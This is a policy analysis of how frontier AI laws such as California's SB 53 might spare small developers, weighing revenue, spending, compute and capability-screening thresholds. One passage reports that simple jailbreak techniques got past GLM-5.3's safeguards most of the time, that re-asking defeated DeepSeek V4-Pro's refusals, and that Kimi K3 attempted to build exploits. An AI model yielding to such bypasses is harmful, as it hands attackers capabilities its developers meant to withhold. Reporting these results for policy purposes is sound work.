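Defenders of the exemption can reply that new dangers appear first at the largest developers, and the evidence from 2026 supports them. In every comparison above, a well-known US company had the capability months before any open-weight developer. A law that covers only the largest developers would therefore usually cover the first model with a new dangerous capability. A laboratory with billions in funding but no revenue, or a specialised model trained on biological data, could be an exception.

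They can also reply that few companies can afford to compete at the frontier. Brookings counted five to eight companies in SB 53's higher tier, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier. According to a statement in a California Legislature bill analysis, companies above 10^26 operations spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. This is true of the leading models, but the cost of reaching 10^26 operations is falling to tens of millions. The argument is therefore a better reason to exempt small developers today than to keep the threshold fixed.

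The best reply is that the delay before a capability spreads gives everyone else time to prepare. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before similar models were widely available, and that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Supervising the largest developers can provide early warning even if it does nothing to stop the capability from spreading.

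How useful the warning is depends on how quickly people can act on it. A software company can fix a known flaw within days, but a hospital may take months to install the fix. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web, makes a similar comparison between hospitals and ransomware crews, which can change their tactics in a week. Biological defences such as new vaccines and stockpiles can take years. A delay of four to eight months may be long enough to repair much of the most important software but far too short to prepare for a new pathogen. AISI measured the delay only for hacking and warned against applying it to other capabilities.

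The warning also has to reach people. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model. But Anthropic chose to announce Mythos Preview and share it with defenders, and no law required it to give anyone a head start.

### Safety practices at large and small developers

Exempting small developers would matter less if they were as careful as large ones. The published evidence suggests that a developer's revenue is a poor predictor of how careful it is.

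In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours strict regulation, published an expert panel's grades for eight AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba received a D or lower. Meta and Alibaba each have more than $100 billion in annual revenue, far more than Anthropic or OpenAI, yet did about as badly as Z.ai, which is tiny by comparison.

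Frontier safety frameworks are more common at large companies. The evaluation group METR counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. But the list includes Cohere, a mid-sized Canadian developer, and Magic, a small start-up that makes coding tools. Smaller developers can evidently write a framework, though these two may be unusually conscientious.

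Some small developers also take precautions that no frontier law requires. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained Evo 2, its open-weight model of DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Evo 2 falls outside the US definition of a frontier model on two grounds: it took only about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, and it is not a general-purpose model.

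Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3 than its earlier grade would suggest. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen report that the company also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic go further by requiring organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

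Using simple techniques, Fasano and colleagues bypassed the safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but government testers found similar weaknesses in other open-weight models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to build exploits, and AISI's researchers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by asking again a few times.

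These comparisons can't isolate the effect of a developer's size, because the weakly safeguarded models are also open-weight and Chinese, while the strongly safeguarded ones are closed and American. A lawmaker setting a revenue threshold would most want a comparison of large and small US developers of closed models, but nobody has published a good one. SB 53 will not produce one, because it requires safety frameworks only from developers above its threshold. The White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for hacking risk will not help much either, since they reportedly leave out open-weight models.

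## Rules that spare small developers without exempting dangerous systems

In November 2026, California's government recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout the training and use of their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the standards apply to a start-up with ten employees, the state will need a way to check its models without making it pay what OpenAI pays. Lawmakers can change what triggers the expensive duties, make those duties cheaper, or place them on another company in the supply chain. Good rules cost small developers little, miss few dangerous systems, and are simple enough for officials to administer.

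### Regulating companies by research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base frontier regulation on how much a company spends on AI research and development. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on it in the last calendar year or plans to this year, though the figure is illustrative. The total includes only work meant to produce general-purpose models with reasoning comparable to a typical human's, so spending on a spam filter would not count.

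One objection to compute thresholds is that nobody has settled what to count. Developers use some models to write training data for others, and training runs often crash and restart from a saved copy. Suppose a final training run takes 8 × 10^25 operations, generating its data takes 10^25, and work repeated after crashes takes 1.5 × 10^25. The model passes a threshold of 10^26 only if the law counts all three. States could count differently, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

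Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some dangers do not come from any single model. A spy could steal a secret training method, an employee could sabotage a company's safety systems, or dozens of small models could work together on a task that none could manage alone. Duties on the whole company can cover all three dangers. Such duties also avoid disputes about what counts as a "new" model, because the company could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any of its models.

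A spending threshold imposes no compliance costs on small developers, and unlike the revenue threshold in California's SB 53, it covers a well-funded lab with no customers. It also counts planned spending, so the duties would start without the delay caused by SB 53's use of the previous year's revenue.

However, $1 billion a year is a high threshold. Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion, and it would stay exempt if it spent that evenly over four years, at $750 million a year. A lower threshold would cover it, but no practical spending threshold would cover a company that spends $50,000 fine-tuning someone else's open-weight model. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier, and they recommend heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. When they wrote in July 2025, the spread of such models was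 still a prediction. Since GLM-5.3, such models have been the main problem for their proposal, at least for hacking.

Accountants can check total spending more easily than outsiders can check training compute. A company might still try to evade the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that bank regulators already group companies under common control, and that evasion would be obvious among so few firms. Relabelling research spending as something else is harder to catch, because whether it counts as research depends on the purpose of the work. Officials could compare a company's figures with its claims for research tax credits, which give it a reason to report more.

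### Testing for danger first

Under a capability trigger, a developer has to meet the full obligations only if tests show that its model has a dangerous ability. To keep testing costs down, the law could require a short screening test of every model above a low compute threshold and reserve longer tests for the models that fail. Bommasani and colleagues favour a similar use of compute, as an inexpensive first filter.

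Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would avoid looking for dangerous abilities if finding one brought new duties. This objection is a good reason not to rely on voluntary testing, but it is much weaker against a mandatory test that someone else runs. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, and many concluded that it did not.

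No published figures exist for the cost or accuracy of such a screening system, so the numbers below are assumptions. Suppose 200 small developers each train one model a year, and four of the models are dangerous. Full duties cost $10 million per developer and prevent $20 million of harm if the model is dangerous, but none if it is safe. A screening test costs $20,000, misses 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A fuller test of the flagged models costs $500,000, misses 5% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

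| Design | Developers owing full duties | Dangerous models missed | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt everyone | 0 | 4 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Full duties for everyone | 200 | 0 | $2 billion | $80 million | −$1.92 billion |
| Screening test only | 13.4 | 0.4 | $138 million | $72 million | −$66 million |
| Screening test, then fuller test | 4.4 | 0.6 | $55 million | $68 million | $14 million |

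Screening all 200 models costs $4 million. Most of the $138 million in the third row comes from false alarms, because about ten developers of safe models would each pay $10 million for unnecessary duties. The fuller test removes nine-tenths of those false alarms. A developer that passes the screening test pays $20,000, less than 0.1% of a $30 million budget.

If the screening test missed half of the dangerous models instead of a tenth, the net benefit of the two-stage design would fall to about zero. Officials would struggle to measure the miss rate because so few dangerous models are known. A tester who asks only simple questions may also overlook an ability that a determined user could bring out. However, if catching a dangerous model were worth $40 million instead of $20 million, even the single test would be worthwhile.

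Screening also happens too late to protect a model from theft during training, but it can still happen before release, which matters most for open-weight models. Models below the compute filter, including most fine-tuned ones, would not be screened at all.

### Lowering the cost of compliance

Governments can also keep a duty but reduce its fixed cost. Test design is the best part to share, because one good design can serve every developer. If ten developers each spend $3 million designing similar tests and $1 million running them, they spend $40 million in total. If they shared one design, they would spend $13 million, or $1.3 million each.

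California has begun to build some of what small developers would need to meet safety rules. SB 53 sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes as supporting AI research and safety testing. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety. In an analysis written before the bill passed, the same committee described a state commission that would publish standards and procedures. A start-up could follow a published standard instead of paying lawyers and safety experts to write its own.

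Companies may need a public body to share safety information with each other. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers who exchange this information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a government or private intermediary. Public ownership of the tests would also avoid the disputes over joint costs that arose among chemical companies under REACH. The main danger is that developers would train their models to pass a test they had seen, so the testers would have to keep some questions secret and replace them often.

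Standard templates are even cheaper. Bommasani and colleagues suggest simple electronic forms for incident reports, with more documentation for more serious incidents. A template works well for facts such as when an incident began, but less well for a safety framework, because a developer could fill in every box without thinking about its own model.

Another California law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) analyses an earlier version of the bill, which also set minimum standards for auditors' work. A registry helps a start-up find a competent auditor, and minimum standards discourage auditors from competing by being lenient. But the standards could also make auditors scarcer and more expensive, which would hurt small developers most.

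Scaled registration fees would do little on their own to help small developers, because fees are usually a small part of compliance costs. They could help more if large developers' fees paid for small developers' tests. Twenty of the fuller tests in the earlier example would cost $10 million. Five companies with revenue of $5 billion each could cover that by paying $2 million each, or 0.04% of revenue. The agency would then depend on the largest companies for money, so the legislature should fix the fees in advance instead of letting the companies negotiate them.

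Phase-in periods give a developer time to raise money and hire staff, but its model is no less dangerous during that time. A sensible phase-in would therefore delay the written framework and the first audit but require testing and incident reporting from the start.

Developers avoid repeated paperwork when governments accept compliance with each other's rules. Suppose a developer has written a framework for California and would spend $300,000 a year adapting it for each of New York, Illinois and the European Union. If all three accepted the California version, the developer would save $900,000 a year. The saving would matter most to developers with few lawyers. Each government should accept only rules at least as strict as its own, or developers will all seek approval from the most lenient government.

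All these measures have an advantage over an exemption because they leave the duty in place. Public subsidies still share the problem Kaplow identified with exemptions, since they keep in business some firms that could not pay the full cost of making their products safe. Screening first would limit this problem by directing most of the money to the few developers whose models need the duties.

### Duties on other companies

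A government can learn about training runs from the companies that supply the chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that large data centres send auditors anonymised reports on how customers use them. Auditors could also send mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to solve its puzzle in time might be in use for an undeclared training run. Auditors would learn that the chip was in use but not what it was computing. Companies that refused oversight would lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

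This would cost a small developer almost nothing, since the data centre would do the reporting. It also suits large training runs, which use many chips at once. With chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A fine-tuning run of 10^22 operations needs 29 chips for ten days, which looks like ordinary commercial use. According to the proposal, reporting would be much less useful if developers learned to spread training across many sites, or if better algorithms let them train dangerous models with far fewer chips.

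Websites that host open-weight models could cover part of that gap. A law might require hosts to see a screening result before publishing the weights of a model that people could use for hacking or biology. The host would not need to know how the developer trained the model, so the rule would also cover fine-tuned models. It would miss models that developers publish on their own websites, on foreign hosts or through file-sharing networks, but it would still slow the spread of a dangerous model because most users download from a few popular sites.

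Ball proposes another option, in which developers could choose to seek certification from a private body authorised and overseen by the government. In return, they would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause with their models. Several bodies would compete on cost and methods, with safeguards to stop them from lowering standards to attract developers. Because the system is voluntary, a small developer that cannot afford it can stay out.

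Protection from lawsuits, offered as a reward for certification, would be worth least to the small developers that a size threshold already exempts. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and each faces a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion lawsuit over users' misuse. Certification costs $1 million a year. A company worth $20 billion would have to pay the whole claim, so protection is worth $10 million a year to it. A start-up worth $20 million can lose at most $20 million, so protection is worth only $200,000 a year to it. Only the large company would seek certification.

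Compulsory insurance would correct this by basing premiums on danger instead of size. If both developers had to carry $1 billion in cover, each would pay at least $10 million a year, and a start-up with a safer model would pay less. For a start-up with a dangerous model and a $30 million budget, the premium would take a third of its spending and might close it, which could be the right result if the model is that dangerous. However, insurers have almost no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, so they would need the same screening tests that a capability trigger requires.

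### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Putting duties on one company can change how much another spends on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with a regulator, a general-purpose developer (G) and a specialist (D) that adapts G's technology for a particular use.

The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for G, for D or for both. G and D then agree on how to divide the revenue, with G receiving a share δ. Next, G brings the technology to a safety level β₀, at a cost of c₀β₀². D then raises it to a final level β₁, at a cost of c₁(β₁ − β₀)². In the simplest version, the product earns rβ₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. If either company refuses to take part, both earn nothing.

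Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1, and the companies divide the revenue equally. Without a rule, each company gains 0.5 from an extra unit of safety and invests until the next unit would cost that much. Each therefore adds 0.25, which brings final safety to 0.5. The table compares this with three sets of rules. The case with a minimum of 0.38 follows from the same equations, and the other two use minimums that Laufer and colleagues chose.

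| Minimum for G | Minimum for D | G's safety level | Final safety | G's profit | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With no rule, D adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever G does, so if G invests nothing, the product is half as safe and earns half as much. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.49 for D, G can invest nothing because D has to bring the product up to 0.49 by itself. G loses a little revenue but saves its whole investment. D still makes a tiny profit, so it stays in the market, and the product ends up less safe than it was without the rule (0.49 instead of 0.5).

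In this example, a minimum below 0.375 has no effect, because G would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one above 0.5 raises it. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get a share of the revenue, some weak rule on D alone will lower safety.

Safety minimums for both companies prevent G from leaving the safety work to D. In the last row of the table, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third. Each company gains from the other's investment, but neither can trust the other to invest more without a rule. This gives companies a reason besides hurting their rivals to ask for regulation.

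The result assumes that costs rise faster than safety. The proof uses squared costs, although Laufer and colleagues expect the result to hold for higher powers too. It also assumes that D can make up for whatever G leaves out. A start-up can add a filter to a chatbot, but it probably cannot remove a general-purpose model's knowledge of how to build a weapon.

The assumption that customers pay for safety matters most for catastrophic risk. If customers paid nothing for safety, neither company would invest in it without a rule, so a weak rule could not reduce safety. The model therefore fits accuracy or privacy better than the risk that an AI system helps a stranger make a weapon.

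Laufer and colleagues also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose both performance and safety. Rules backfired when they fell mainly on the specialist and required slightly less safety than there would be without regulation. When rules helped both companies, they fell about equally on each.

None of this shows that exempting small developers backfires. The theorem concerns weak rules that apply only to specialists, whereas SB 53 places its duties on the companies that train frontier models. The theorem is a better argument against Andreessen Horowitz's preferred approach of regulating only the uses of AI, which would leave most of the duties with the smaller companies that build on others' models.

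### Thresholds that can move both ways

Any threshold will need updating. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to provide a way to change what a threshold measures as well as its value, and to match each threshold to the purpose of the duty it triggers. The Institute for Law & AI warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete.

A compute threshold meant to cover only the few developers at the frontier should rise as their training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability should fall as algorithms improve. Suppose both thresholds start at 10^26 operations, the largest runs grow fourfold each year, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. After two years, the first threshold should be 1.6 × 10^27 and the second 1.25 × 10^25. They would differ by a factor of 128, so a single number cannot serve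 both purposes.

A law could therefore use two thresholds. The threshold for screening tests would fall as algorithms improved, while the one for audits and detailed frameworks would rise as the frontier advanced. Developers whose models failed the screening tests would owe the heavier duties even if those models were below the upper threshold. When the lower threshold fell, most small developers would face only the cheap screening tests, which answers much of the concern behind the FRONTIER Act's rule that officials may only raise thresholds.

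California's yearly review can only recommend changes to the legislature. According to the California Department of Technology, those recommendations must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it, how simple that is to determine and whether outsiders can check. These criteria favour compute and revenue over test results. The department must also align its definitions with any federal ones where that suits the law's purposes, so a federal threshold that could only rise might raise California's too.

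The review will also need evidence about models below the threshold. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which acting too early can lock in bad policies and acting too late can leave people unprotected. SB 53 addresses this by gathering evidence for later laws, but it requires risk assessments only from large developers. Officials could fill part of this gap by testing open-weight models, which they can download without permission. Screening 50 popular models below the threshold each year, at $20,000 per model, would cost $1 million annually.

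Developers and investors would still need protection from sudden changes. The legislature could let officials lower the screening threshold by no more than half each year, after publishing test results that justified the change and giving a year's notice. Because the compute needed for a given ability falls faster than that, officials would also need the power to designate a single dangerous model immediately, as the European Commission can.
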